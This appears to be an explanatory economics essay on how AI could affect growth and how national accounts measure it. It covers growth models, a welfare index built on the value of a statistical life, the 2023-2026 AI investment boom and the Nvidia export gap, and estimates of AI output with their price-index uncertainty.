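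Riedel answered that automation usually means making more of something people could already produce, at least in small amounts, and that it was hard to think of a product that would be impossible without full automation, however long people had to develop it. Trammell then added "new goods" to the title of the post. Riedel still thought that a real break with the past would require rather extreme assumptions, and that studying what people want would reduce the uncertainty more than studying which products might appear.

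Riedel correctly attributes the slowdown to non-homothetic tastes, on which all these results depend. In Riedel's version, the slowdown can also be gradual. If r₁ is 30 percent and r₂ is 2 percent, GDP growth is still 16 percent after 35 years and 6 percent after a century. Growth falls abruptly to 1.5 percent in Trammell's model only if good 2 stops improving altogether in the same year that good 1 takes off. Trammell said he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the direct effect of automation on growth, and noted that they could speed growth up if their output grew faster than average.

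### Robots that build robots

The argument for explosive GDP growth is simple. Suppose there are K robots that can make anything, including more robots, and each can produce the equivalent of A robots a year. Total output is AK. If people save a fraction s of it in the form of new robots, then

growth of robots and of output = sAK / K = sA

If each robot can build two robots a year and a quarter of output is saved, the economy grows 50 percent a year without any further progress in technology. If technology also improves, growth accelerates. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek found that AI typically speeds up growth when it lets machines reproduce themselves in this way.

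Trammell uses octopuses to suggest how high A could go. Given enough natural resources, they can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. Robots might multiply faster, because a specialized supply chain could build them, whereas an octopus egg has to build an entire octopus by itself. If a fifth of output is saved, an A of 250,000 means growth of 5 million percent a year.

He gives a second argument that does not depend on reproduction. If machines could do everything people do at 100 times the speed, they could fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten years. He sees two gaps in this argument. Some research has to happen one step at a time, however many researchers there are, and machines could change the direction of history as well as its speed, for instance by introducing many more new goods.

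The models with slow growth also make a large simplification by assuming that people consume everything the economy produces. An economy that is multiplying its robots invests a great deal, and official GDP counts new machines as final output alongside consumption. If new robots made up 30 percent of spending and the number built doubled each year, they would add 30 percentage points to GDP growth, even if consumers had shifted their spending to something whose output grows slowly, such as string quartet performances. GDP growth could stay low during such a boom only if investment were a small part of spending or statisticians measured it badly. Investment would not raise growth in this way under Trammell's own definition of real GDP, which is what consumption would be if nobody saved.

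The models also assume that all consumers are identical and that utility is a sum over separate goods, so having a car does not make a road more useful. Trammell agrees with Riedel that this is unrealistic.

### Trammell's odds

Trammell's central estimate for a world in which machines do everything is the octopus figure, which puts growth six or seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above today's. He has little confidence in it, and puts a 50 percent chance on peak growth being between one and twelve orders of magnitude above the current rate, which leaves a 25 percent chance that it falls below that range. Starting from 3 percent a year, an increase of one order of magnitude would mean growth of 30 percent a year, and an increase of twelve would multiply output by 30 billion in a year.

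He also sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply holds GDP back permanently before growth has risen tenfold. It could be raw materials, natural beaches, historical artifacts, some aspect of government or the human touch. Combining this with the quarter from the other case gives

chance that peak growth is at most ten times today's = 1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

Trammell's median forecast is therefore a peak of roughly 30 percent a year, the threshold that Davidson used for explosive growth. Although he considers the argument for self-reproducing robots powerful, he gives even odds that measured growth will never exceed the bottom of the range that other people call transformative. The year before, in the Epoch AI interview, he had thought tenfold growth within 50 years more likely than not. These estimates are personal judgments, and Trammell says he is better at generating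 insights than at weighing them.

Some of the limits on his list would restrain GDP growth only because people value the scarce thing. For example, a government could remove the limit that beaches place on growth by making it illegal to rent them. Spending would shift to goods that robots make in ever larger numbers, and GDP growth would explode, although people would be worse off. Banning string quartets would have the same effect in the first model.

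He does not think slow GDP growth of this kind would show that AI had changed little. Robots would be making far more of everything people make today, and anyone living through it would easily notice. He also puts little weight on obstacles such as occupational licensing, since some country would eventually let machines do the work.

### An ocean of orange juice

One way to stop a good from losing its weight in GDP is to value output at the prices of a fixed year, as Wentworth did with laptops and smartphones at 1960 prices in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* Trammell rejects this approach. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at today's prices would be astronomical, but the result would be a strange world where people on the beach had free orange juice. In reply to a comment that quoted Wentworth, he wrote that if caviar became cheap and a car could run on it, GDP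 at this year's prices might balloon without the world looking much different.

Riedel made the same point with actual transistor figures. If a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949 and factories now make almost 10²¹ a year, a year's output at 1949 prices is worth nearly 10²⁴ dollars, roughly ten billion times the size of the actual world economy. Riedel also considered dividing future GDP by the future cost of everything people buy today. That fails in the opposite way, because the items whose prices fall most slowly eventually make up almost the whole cost.

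Trammell expects that no single index will suffice. He suggests energy consumption as a measure of how fast humanity is using up the resources of the universe. He thinks chained GDP might be a reasonable measure after all of how fast the world seems to be changing, if people give goods their attention in proportion to their spending. To measure how well off people are, he and the Stanford economist Chad Jones have proposed an index that does not use real GDP.

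### Welfare from wages and interest rates

Their measure starts from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists infer from the money people accept in return for small risks of death. In an example from Pethokoukis's *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, workers want $1,000 more a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000. Ten thousand workers would together receive an extra $10 million for one additional death, so the VSL is $10 million.

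A person who dies loses the utility of the rest of their life. Workers compare the risk of that loss with the benefit of extra money, so

VSL = remaining lifetime utility / utility of one more dollar

If life gets better, the VSL rises. It also rises if people become rich enough that a dollar matters less to them, and the measure has to remove this effect. Nobody can observe the utility of a dollar, but people's saving shows how fast it changes. A saver gives up a dollar today to have more next year, and is content to do so only if the interest i makes up for their impatience, ρ, and for the fall in what a dollar is worth to them. The utility of a dollar must therefore change at a rate of ρ − i, which gives

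growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + ρ − i

The formula doesn't require a list of goods. It also doesn't require a deflator, because inflation raises the VSL and tends to raise interest rates too. In principle, the formula captures everything that makes life worth living, including new products, clean air and political freedom.

In Trammell and Jones' baseline, the American value of a statistical life grew by 6.0 percent a year from 1940 to 2024. Assuming impatience of 1 percent and an interest rate of 4.7 percent, lifetime utility grew by 2.3 percent a year and rose almost sevenfold. The usual method, which applies a fixed utility function to consumption growth, gives roughly a doubling. Trammell and Jones interpret the gap as the value of new and better goods. For example, more of the goods available in 1836 would not have saved Nathan Rothschild, the richest man of the 1830s, who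 died of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today.

The result is fragile. *When GDP Misleads* warns that if the correct interest rate is four percentage points above that on short-term government debt, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. The baseline itself has an odd pattern:

| Period | Growth of lifetime utility per year |
|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.1% |
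| 1950–1960 | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | −0.5% |

All of the gain comes before 1980, and lifetime utility declines during the decades that brought personal computers, the internet and smartphones. The data may partly explain this, since the figures up to 1980 come from one study of wages in dangerous jobs, while the 2024 figure is the one the Department of Transportation uses. Trammell doubted in an earlier post, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, that much could be learned by joining the two, because different methods give such different values.

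The VSL may also rise for reasons other than life getting better. People might fear death more because they have stopped believing in heaven, or have become more aware of the dangers of jobs such as coal mining. Trammell and Jones suggest that benefits of AI missing from GDP could appear in the VSL, but their current data could not show this soon. The wage study has one estimate per decade, and changing the assumed interest rate by one percentage point shifts measured welfare growth by one percentage point a year.

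## The AI investment boom in the US national accounts, 2023 to 2026

The US national accounts are published every quarter and already cover three years of heavy AI spending, whereas the value of a statistical life may take a decade to reflect AI. According to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), American investment in computing equipment has nearly tripled since 2023, to roughly $400 billion a year. Yet real GDP grew by only about 2.2 percent over the latest four quarters.

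Part of the explanation is that the increase in computing investment is small relative to the economy, at about 0.9 percent of GDP. Over three years, it would have added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, even if American factories had made all the equipment. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) also counts communications equipment and data center construction, and gets about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. But most of the equipment is imported.

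### The import offset

A foreign server works like the baker's foreign oven: buying it raises investment and imports by the same amount, so GDP does not change.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports figures from three Federal Reserve Board economists who separated AI investment from AI imports. In the last quarter of 2025, spending on software, data centers, power infrastructure and computing equipment added about 0.75 percentage points to growth. Net imports of AI equipment subtracted 0.61 points, leaving a net contribution of 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, AI spending added 0.73 points after subtracting 0.45 for imports of computers and parts. The net effect therefore varies a lot between quarters, depending on how much equipment arrives. AI-related products made up 23 percent of all US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent two years earlier.

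The strong third quarter of 2026 had the same pattern. Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the first official estimate. In the November revision, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

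These are accounting figures, and they do not show what would have happened without the boom. Furman tried to estimate that with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and the equipment inside them was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumed that 75 percent of this went on imports, with a much higher share for computers (about 90 percent) than for construction (about 10 percent). The direct addition to GDP is then

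1.3% × (1 − 0.75) = 0.3%

The model's estimate is also about 0.3 percent, so the indirect effects must roughly cancel. Construction workers spend their wages, which raises output elsewhere, but the Federal Reserve keeps interest rates higher than it otherwise would, which holds back housing. Private investment outside computing and data centers has fallen from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Furman finds that the stock market boom adds about as much to GDP as the investment in buildings and machines, because people who feel richer spend more, and that the two together have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. He warns that this is only one model, and it leaves out any productivity gains from using AI.

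### Did AI drive growth in early 2025?

A year earlier, Furman himself had produced the best-known figure for the opposite view. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his calculation that information-processing equipment and software were only 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth, and that without them GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39 percent of growth in the third quarter of that year to AI-related investment. According to Gizmodo, Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, has since described the contribution of AI investment to growth in 2025 as "basically zero".

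Most of the disagreement comes from what each figure includes. Furman's 92 percent covers all investment in equipment and software, without subtracting imports. Hatzius subtracts imports, and in remarks quoted by Futurism he says this is why his figure is so small.

The 92 percent also includes a great deal of software that companies would have bought without AI. In his 2026 estimate, Furman leaves out software and counts only spending above the earlier trend.

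A share of growth is also a poor measure when growth is slow. If the economy grows by 1.3 percent and computing investment contributes 1.2 points, the investment's share is 92 percent. If the economy grows by 2 percent, the same 1.2 points are a 60 percent share. Two percent is roughly the average of the revised rates Brown gives for those two quarters (0.1 and 4 percent).

Furman said at the time that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and he guessed very roughly that growth in other industries could have replaced about half of what the boom contributed. He did not claim that the economy would have stood still without AI. On this reading, his 2025 and 2026 figures are compatible, because AI investment was the fastest-growing part of spending but added much less to American production.

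### The chip that Nvidia never exports

Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* describes the import explanation as perhaps the consensus among more sophisticated observers, but incomplete. Epoch AI found a gap in the explanation involving Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips.

Nvidia has no chip factories, so it pays contractors abroad, mainly the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, to make and package the chips it designs. It sells the chips, while they are still abroad, to foreign companies that build them into servers and sell the servers to American data center owners such as Microsoft. In a simplified example from Epoch AI, Nvidia pays its contractors $10,000 for a chip and sells it to a server maker for $40,000, and the data center owner pays $50,000 for it as part of a server.

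Foreign companies have added $20,000 of value, half by making the chip and half by building the server. Nvidia has added the other $30,000 by designing the chip in the United States, so US GDP should rise by $30,000.

| Per chip | What GDP should include | What statisticians record |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data center owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
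| Contribution to US GDP | $30,000 | $0 |

Statisticians subtract the full price of the imported server, which includes Nvidia's $30,000 as well as the foreign value. That would be correct if they had also recorded Nvidia's contribution as an export, but they never do. The same $30,000 would be missing from US GDP if the server went to a data center in France, because the error comes from the unrecorded export.

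Epoch AI checked every category in which the export might have been recorded. US customs records cover goods that cross the US border, but the chip is already in Asia when Nvidia sells it. The designs don't count as an export of intellectual property, because TSMC doesn't pay for them. Merchanting covers goods that an American firm buys abroad and resells abroad in the same condition. Nvidia's chips don't qualify, because its contractors package the bare chips between purchase and resale.

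Other American companies that manufacture abroad mostly avoid the problem. When Apple imports an iPhone and sells it in the United States, only what it paid its contractor counts as an import, so Apple's markup stays in GDP. GDP also includes Nvidia's spending on chip design, as investment in research. Epoch AI compares this to counting the cost of building a furniture factory but never the furniture.

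Taiwan's statisticians follow international rules in leaving Nvidia's markup out of Taiwanese GDP. The markup is therefore also missing from gross world product, the series that Roodman extrapolated and that Christiano uses to define takeoff.

### From 0.3 points to almost 2

To estimate the size of the gap, Epoch AI used the operating profit that Nvidia books in the United States. This averaged about $30 billion a quarter in 2025, or about 0.4 percent of GDP over the year. An error of constant size would make GDP too low without affecting its growth rate. What lowers measured growth is the increase in the missing amount:

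understatement of growth = increase in missing value over the year / GDP

Epoch AI estimates that GDP growth was understated by about 0.3 percentage points in the year before its August 2026 report. GDP was a little over $30 trillion, so the value missing from it rose by roughly $90 billion.

If Nvidia's profits keep growing at the same exponential rate, the understatement reaches 1.78 points by the last quarter of 2028. Its US profits would then have to be rising by more than $500 billion a year, over four times its total US profits in the year to January 2026. That could happen if AI spending continues to multiply, but competitors could cut into Nvidia's margins or its customers could run short of money. If profits levelled off, the error in growth would disappear, and if they fell, measured growth would be too high. The extrapolation is therefore best read as an illustration of how fast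 the gap could widen.

The current figure of 0.3 points is also approximate. Some chips may enter the country at an import price that excludes Nvidia's margin, which would make the true gap smaller. But operating profit leaves out what Nvidia spends in the United States on coordinating production, which makes the estimate slightly too low. Profit is also measured in dollars, so the effect on real growth depends on the deflator that statisticians would choose for the missing exports. If Nvidia charged more for the same chips, its profit would rise but real output would not.

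The gap also affects Furman's simulation. His import share comes from the trade data, which count the full price of a foreign-built server as foreign value. If much of that value is Nvidia's design work, the boom has raised American output by more than 0.3 percent, but his finding that the boom has created few jobs would hardly change.

### Why the income side includes Nvidia

US statisticians call the income-side total gross domestic income (GDI). Nvidia's $30,000 becomes wages for its engineers, profit for its owners and tax for the government. GDI includes all of this as income from American production, no matter where the chip was sold.

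Other errors are too large for a comparison of GDI and GDP to reveal the gap. If Nvidia were the only omission, GDI would be higher than GDP, but in the first quarter of 2026 it was 0.9 percent lower, partly because people underreport their income to the tax authorities. The Bureau of Economic Analysis puts real GDI growth at an annual rate of 2.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.4 percent in the third, both 0.1 percentage points above GDP growth. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is too small compared with the usual revisions to confirm anything. GDI data are also published later, which is one reason most people follow GDP.

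### A rule the Bureau has not adopted

International guidelines already had an answer before the AI boom. They treat the chip as if it had passed through Nvidia's American premises on its way from the factory to the server maker. In the example, the United States would import a chip for $10,000, export it for $40,000 and later import the server for $50,000:

contribution to GDP = $50,000 + $40,000 − ($10,000 + $50,000) = $30,000

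BEA considered the rule in 2014 and decided against adding it to the main accounts. It had no good source of data, since neither the contractor's purchases of materials nor the sales to a third country appear in US customs documents. The rule also drew political objections. Counting chips made in Taiwan as American goods exports would raise the official export figures, which critics said would hinder efforts to bring manufacturing back to the United States. When Epoch AI asked BEA in 2026 to confirm Epoch's analysis, BEA again cited the missing data.

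The 2025 revision of the United Nations guidelines states the rule more explicitly. Epoch AI suggests recording the markup as an export of intellectual property instead, which would avoid classifying Nvidia as a manufacturer but would depart from the international standard. Either change could take years, since BEA took five to implement the previous revision.

### Goldman's explanation

A year earlier, in September 2025, Goldman Sachs had also argued that the official figures understated AI's contribution, but for a different reason. Its analysts estimated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, of which official GDP included only $45 billion. *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022* (Lichtenberg, 2025) gives the corresponding growth rates as about 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points a year, which leaves about 0.2 points uncounted. Goldman's 0.3 points is AI's whole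 contribution, so it does not confirm Epoch AI's 0.3 points, which is only the part the statistics leave out.

The analysts' explanation was that BEA treats chips as intermediate goods, which enter GDP only when somebody buys a finished product such as a laptop. GDP still counts the chip in that case, because the laptop's price includes it. But chips can go uncounted if nobody buys a finished product containing them. Suppose a cloud company imports $40,000 of chips and installs them in servers it builds itself. If statisticians record the import but treat the chips as parts the company used up, they subtract $40,000 without adding any investment, and GDP falls when it should have stayed the same.

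Goldman still holds that semiconductor investment is "undercounted in the business investment statistics", according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). The bank expects AI spending to add 0.6 percentage points to US growth in 2027 if chips count as investment, and 0.2 points if they don't. The error Goldman alleges is missing investment, while the one Epoch AI identifies is a missing export, so the accounts could contain both. Even together, they are small compared with growth of 20 percent a year.

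### Does a $10 replacement cut GDP by $9,990?

*AI Dark Output*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that statisticians will miss most of what AI does. In its main example, a company stops paying an outside provider $10,000 for a human-resources service and does the same work internally with $10 of tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for text. SemiAnalysis concludes that GDP falls by $9,990 even though the same work gets done.

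This is wrong for an ordinary business purchase. Suppose the company makes furniture, sells $100,000 of it to households and buys only the human-resources service.

| | Outside service | Same work with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value added by the service provider | $10,000 | $0 |
| Value added by the AI company | $0 | $10 |
| Value added by the furniture maker | $90,000 | $99,990 |
| GDP | $100,000 | $100,000 |

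The service was an intermediate input, like the baker's AI scheduling, so the price of the furniture already included its cost. When the furniture maker stops buying it, the provider's value added disappears and the furniture maker's rises by almost as much, because money that went to the provider's wages is now the furniture maker's profit. GDP stays about the same even if the provider's former staff find no other work, unless they spend less and other firms then cut production. If they do find work, GDP rises.

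A price cut can lower nominal GDP. If competition forces the furniture maker to pass on its saving, households pay $90,010 for the same furniture and nominal GDP falls by $9,990. Real GDP does not fall as long as the price index for furniture reflects the cut, which is easy to measure when the tables and chairs have not changed.

The $9,990 figure can be right when the purchase counts as final output. Custom software is the most important case for businesses, because statisticians treat it as investment. If a company stops paying a developer $10,000 for a program and has AI write it for $10, recorded investment falls by almost $9,990, since statisticians value a firm's in-house software at cost. Real investment falls too unless the deflator shows that programs have become cheaper. Purchases by government offices present a similar problem, as do purchases by households, such as the $20 legal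 memo. US GDP would also fall if the provider's customer had been a foreign company, because the United States would lose an export.

SemiAnalysis has a stronger argument about prices. Statisticians have no unit of legal or consulting work, so they divide what firms earn by a price index that takes little account of efficiency. The official consumer price index for legal services rose 4.6-fold between 1987 and 2024, although software had made simple documents much cheaper to produce. But when the client is a business, an index that is too high understates both what the law firm produced and what its client used. The two errors cancel in total GDP, much as errors in chip prices can when the price index for computers is right. They still distort the figures for each industry, making law firms look less productive than they are and their clients look more productive than they are.

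The firm also estimates that current AI could substantially help with or automate tasks on which employers spend about $1.5 trillion. It warns that this figure measures exposed labor, not missing output, and says that most of the evidence it has collected shows AI helping workers rather than replacing them. It also does not think that most of AI's output will come from replacing existing work. For example, if a literature review costs $2 instead of $2,000, a company may order one before every project. The accounts would record $2 each time, plus whatever the reviews add to the company's sales. If the reviews add nothing that customers will pay for, GDP should not include any further value from them.

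### What the 2025 standard changes

The 2025 revision of the United Nations' System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for GDP, makes AI a distinct type of software, as Coyle and Poquiz explain. This should make AI investment easier to see, but it may not change total investment much, because software already counted as investment. AI services that firms buy from others are still intermediate inputs.

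The new standard's treatment of data has a larger effect. It recommends recording data as an asset, valued at the cost of producing them. If a company pays staff $1 million to collect and label material for training a model, statisticians following the standard would add $1 million to investment, plus a markup if the company expects to profit from the data. This cost is a weak guide to what the data are worth, since the recorded value does not change when better models make old data more useful. Coyle and Poquiz point out that using the value of the AI services instead would be circular, because the value of the input would depend on the value of the output.

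Earlier revisions of this kind raised the level of GDP more than its growth. According to SemiAnalysis, counting research and development as investment added a total of about $3.6 trillion to US output in the 1990s, but growth rose only slightly because the addition was spread evenly over the decade. Spending on data could have a bigger effect on growth if it is increasing much faster than the economy.

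### Productivity in 2026

If AI is already making American workers more productive, output per hour should rise faster than before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, with no increase in hours worked. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate, which was 3.6 percent. Over the whole year, output per hour grew 2.4 percent.

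Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. The new rate is about the average since 1947 and below the 2.8 percent of the computer boom between 1995 and 2004. The period begins three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the whole cause of the improvement. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, though he describes the signs as debatable and visible only "if you squint". Correcting the Nvidia gap would add a few tenths of a point to the latest figures, but would not show that the chips' users have become more productive.

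The share of business output that goes to workers was 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The shift in the furniture example would lower this share, because the provider's wages become the furniture maker's profit while GDP stays the same. Growth in Nvidia's profits would also lower it if they were fully counted, as would causes unrelated to AI.

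## Measuring AI by computing power and quality-adjusted output

No single line in the US accounts shows how much AI the country produces, because spending on it falls under cloud computing, software publishing, professional services and many other industries. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, point out that most research covers how AI is used and that economists know little about its production. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) gives a first estimate of total US AI production for 2023 to 2025. Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia and also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

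### From electricity to spending

AI chips have known power ratings, so data centers' electricity use indicates how many chips are running. Korinek and McKelvey start with projections of that electricity use and convert them into operating hours for each type of chip, based on its power rating and its share of the installed stock. They then multiply those hours by the rental price for that type of chip.

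Suppose a data center uses 10 million kilowatt-hours, and each chip draws 1.25 kilowatts including cooling. The chips ran for a total of 8 million hours. At a rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, the data center produced $20 million worth of computing. Most large AI companies own their chips or hold long contracts, so this rent is an estimate, like the rent that BEA estimates for homeowners and includes in GDP.

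The same hours also give a physical quantity, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a chip that calculates twice as fast counts as two.

| US total | Spending on AI computing | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37 billion | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 3.4 million |
| 2025 | $219 billion | 10.7 million |

In 2025, spending on computing rose 2.4-fold and computing capacity rose 3.1-fold. Capacity grew faster because newer chips do more calculations per dollar, so the cost of a unit of computing fell by about 23 percent.

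As a check, Korinek and McKelvey estimated spending from worldwide chip sales. That method gives growth of 166 percent in 2025, fairly close to the 142 percent they found for the United States. The 2024 figures are much further apart, at 291 percent from chip sales and 145 percent for the United States. They consider the two methods consistent after adjusting for the difference in geographic coverage.

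### Spending divided by a price index

The next step is to turn spending into a quantity of AI output. The calculation assumes that about half of the computing goes to inference, which means running finished models to answer questions and do tasks, and the other half goes to training and research.

For inference, they use price data that Mert Demirer and colleagues collected from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many companies' models. The data group models by ability and record the cheapest price in each group. At constant ability, the price of a token of text fell by about 97 percent a year, or 35-fold. But models were also writing answers 2.2 times as long each year, so an answer did not get cheaper as quickly as a token did:

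fall in the price of inference = 35 / 2.2 = 16-fold, or 94 percent

growth of inference output = 2.42 × 16 = 39-fold

The rise in spending already reflects the extra chips, so multiplying by the 3.1-fold rise in capacity would count them twice. The same total can be split into the 3.1-fold rise in capacity and a 12-fold rise in output per unit of capacity. Better models and software therefore account for much more of the estimated growth than chips do.

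Training output grew almost ninefold because companies had 3.1 times as much computing power and better algorithms made each unit nearly three times as productive. Averaging the two halves gives 24-fold growth in total AI production, the basis for the headline figure of more than 2,000 percent a year. This simple average is an index at old prices. A Fisher index with the same inputs gives about 18.5-fold growth, so the choice of formula alone changes the result by more than a fifth.

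### Is AI getting cheaper by 40 percent a year or by 94 percent?

The 39-fold figure depends mostly on the fall in prices, and other researchers have found very different rates of decline. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of model ability based on 4,605 benchmark scores. Zhu estimates that the price of a given level of ability fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. An index that followed each model's own price fell by only 7 percent a year. Companies launched better models at close to the old models' prices and left the old prices almost unchanged, as Intel did with its chips in the 2000s.

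Zhu's index covers a later period and averages over all the models on sale, whereas Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest in each group. These differences don't fully explain the gap, because even the cheapest models above a fixed level of ability became only 37 to 57 percent cheaper per year in Zhu's data, depending on the level.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by a factor of 13 a year. For example, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75 percent on a science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could get the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

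Prices also fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level of ability. Roodman and Bye estimate that they fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Korinek and McKelvey's index adds each new level the month after it appears, so it covers most of the steepest fall. An index that took a year to add new levels would show much slower price falls from the same data.

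Zhu's survey of other research includes an OECD index that fell by about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025. It also reports that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a five- to tenfold annual fall for constant benchmark performance. Combining each estimate with the 2.42-fold rise in spending shows how much depends on the index:

| Price estimate | Fall per year | Implied growth of inference output |
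|---|---|---|
| Zhu, following each model's own price | 7% | 2.6-fold |
| Zhu, constant ability | 40% | 4-fold |
| OECD | 58% | 6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 80–90% | 12- to 24-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | 92% | 31-fold |
| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 39-fold |

The estimates cover different periods, so they may differ partly because prices fell faster in some periods than in others. But a statistician choosing a deflator for AI services in 2025 could have justified almost any rate of price decline within the table's range.

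### Benchmark scores and what buyers get

All the indices except the first use benchmarks to determine which models are equally good. Zhu found signs that answers to six of the ten most important benchmarks had leaked into training data. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but a price index also depends on how much better one model is than another. Those gaps did change, and under one statistical method the estimated price decline shrank from 59 to 32 percent a year.

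Even a perfect benchmark score does not measure economic value. Conversable Economist (2026) objects that this kind of quality adjustment tracks what companies produce and only indirectly what buyers want. Extra ability may be very useful up to a point and add little after that. Someone who uses AI to write polite emails gains almost nothing from a model that also knows graduate-level chemistry. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and usefulness is uncertain, and add that people often use more powerful models than simple jobs need.

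The cost of a benchmark answer also leaves out much of the cost of finished work. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that companies pay for failed attempts and for people to check the output. The reader guessed that this total cost falls much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark answer. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen, although the data covered few models.

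### The assumed split and the unknown margins

Korinek and McKelvey had almost no data on how companies divide their computing between inference and training, and based the equal split on anecdotal evidence. AI production would have grown 18-fold in 2025 if inference took 30 percent of computing instead of 50, and 30-fold if it took 70 percent. A split that changed during the year would matter more. If the share of inference had risen from 40 to 60 percent, inference output would have grown 58-fold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing five leading developers use for research, training and inference, so better figures may become available.

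Some of the computing also goes to uses other than language models, which Epoch AI says include image and sound generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems. The estimate assumes that prices fall 16-fold a year for these uses too, but the price of a good film recommendation, for example, may not fall that fast.

Changes in profit margins can also distort the estimate, because the spending figure is based on the cost of production and the price index on what customers pay. If competition forces AI companies to cut their margins, prices fall without any increase in output per chip. Suppose margins fell from 60 to 20 percent of the price over a year. That alone would halve the price, and the true growth of inference output would be 19-fold, not 39-fold. Korinek and McKelvey assume that margins stayed about the same, which they consider consistent with evidence that margins are positive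 but modest.

They think the main result would survive a somewhat smaller quality adjustment. They are right about its direction, because output grew more than spending did even with the slowest price fall in the table. But the size of the increase is far less certain than "somewhat" suggests, since output could have grown threefold or 39-fold.

### AI GDP as the output of an island

To put a single value on the whole AI sector, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that every data center and AI laboratory is on an island, and that all the people and power plants are on the mainland. The island imports electricity and labor and sells AI services to the mainland. Its GDP, which they call AI GDP, is the value of its final output minus the value of its imports.

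New models count as investment, since the island keeps them and uses them to produce better services later. When an AI system helps develop the next model, the work stays on the island, so it doesn't count as an export. New chips raise investment and imports equally, like the baker's foreign oven, so they have no direct effect on AI GDP.

| 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| AI services sold to the mainland | 164.4 |
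| Training of new models | 109.6 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labor for AI services | −11.0 |
| Data center labor | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

This is roughly equal to the revenue of US passenger airlines and less than 1 percent of US GDP. The largest item in the table is calculated by multiplying inference spending by 1.5, not taken from recorded sales. That markup is based on limited information about AI companies' margins. For comparison, consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for generative AI in 2025. The rest would have to be sales to businesses, the value of free services and companies' use of AI in their own products.

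Starting from electricity has the advantage of including free services. A chatbot conversation uses the same chips whether or not the user pays, so it counts toward AI GDP even when the national accounts record no purchase.

### $31 trillion of AI

AI GDP rose about 145 percent in 2025 at current prices. Korinek and McKelvey calculated real growth of about 2,600 percent in both 2024 and 2025, using a chained Fisher index with a separate deflator for each component. Real AI GDP grew faster than AI production because the island's imports of labor and electricity grew much more slowly than its output.

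Two years of such growth multiply AI GDP by 744. Applied to the $42 billion of 2023, this gives

real AI GDP in 2025 = $41.9 billion × 744 = $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars

That is about the size of the US economy. At the prices people paid in 2025, the same output was worth $251 billion, about 125 times less. Another year of growth at the same rate would bring the larger figure to over $800 trillion, several times the output of the world.

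The arithmetic is correct, but the dollar figures depend on the reference year. With 2025 as the reference year, the same index puts AI GDP at $251 billion in 2025 and $337 million in 2023. Both versions show the same growth, but neither dollar figure can be compared with the rest of GDP, because chained components do not add up to a total. At anything like 2023 prices, buying $31 trillion of AI would have taken Americans' whole national income, so they would have bought far less.

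A forecast that AI will produce more than the rest of the economy, in today's dollars, could therefore come true while AI is still a small industry. By this measure, it already came true in 2025, when US growth was ordinary.

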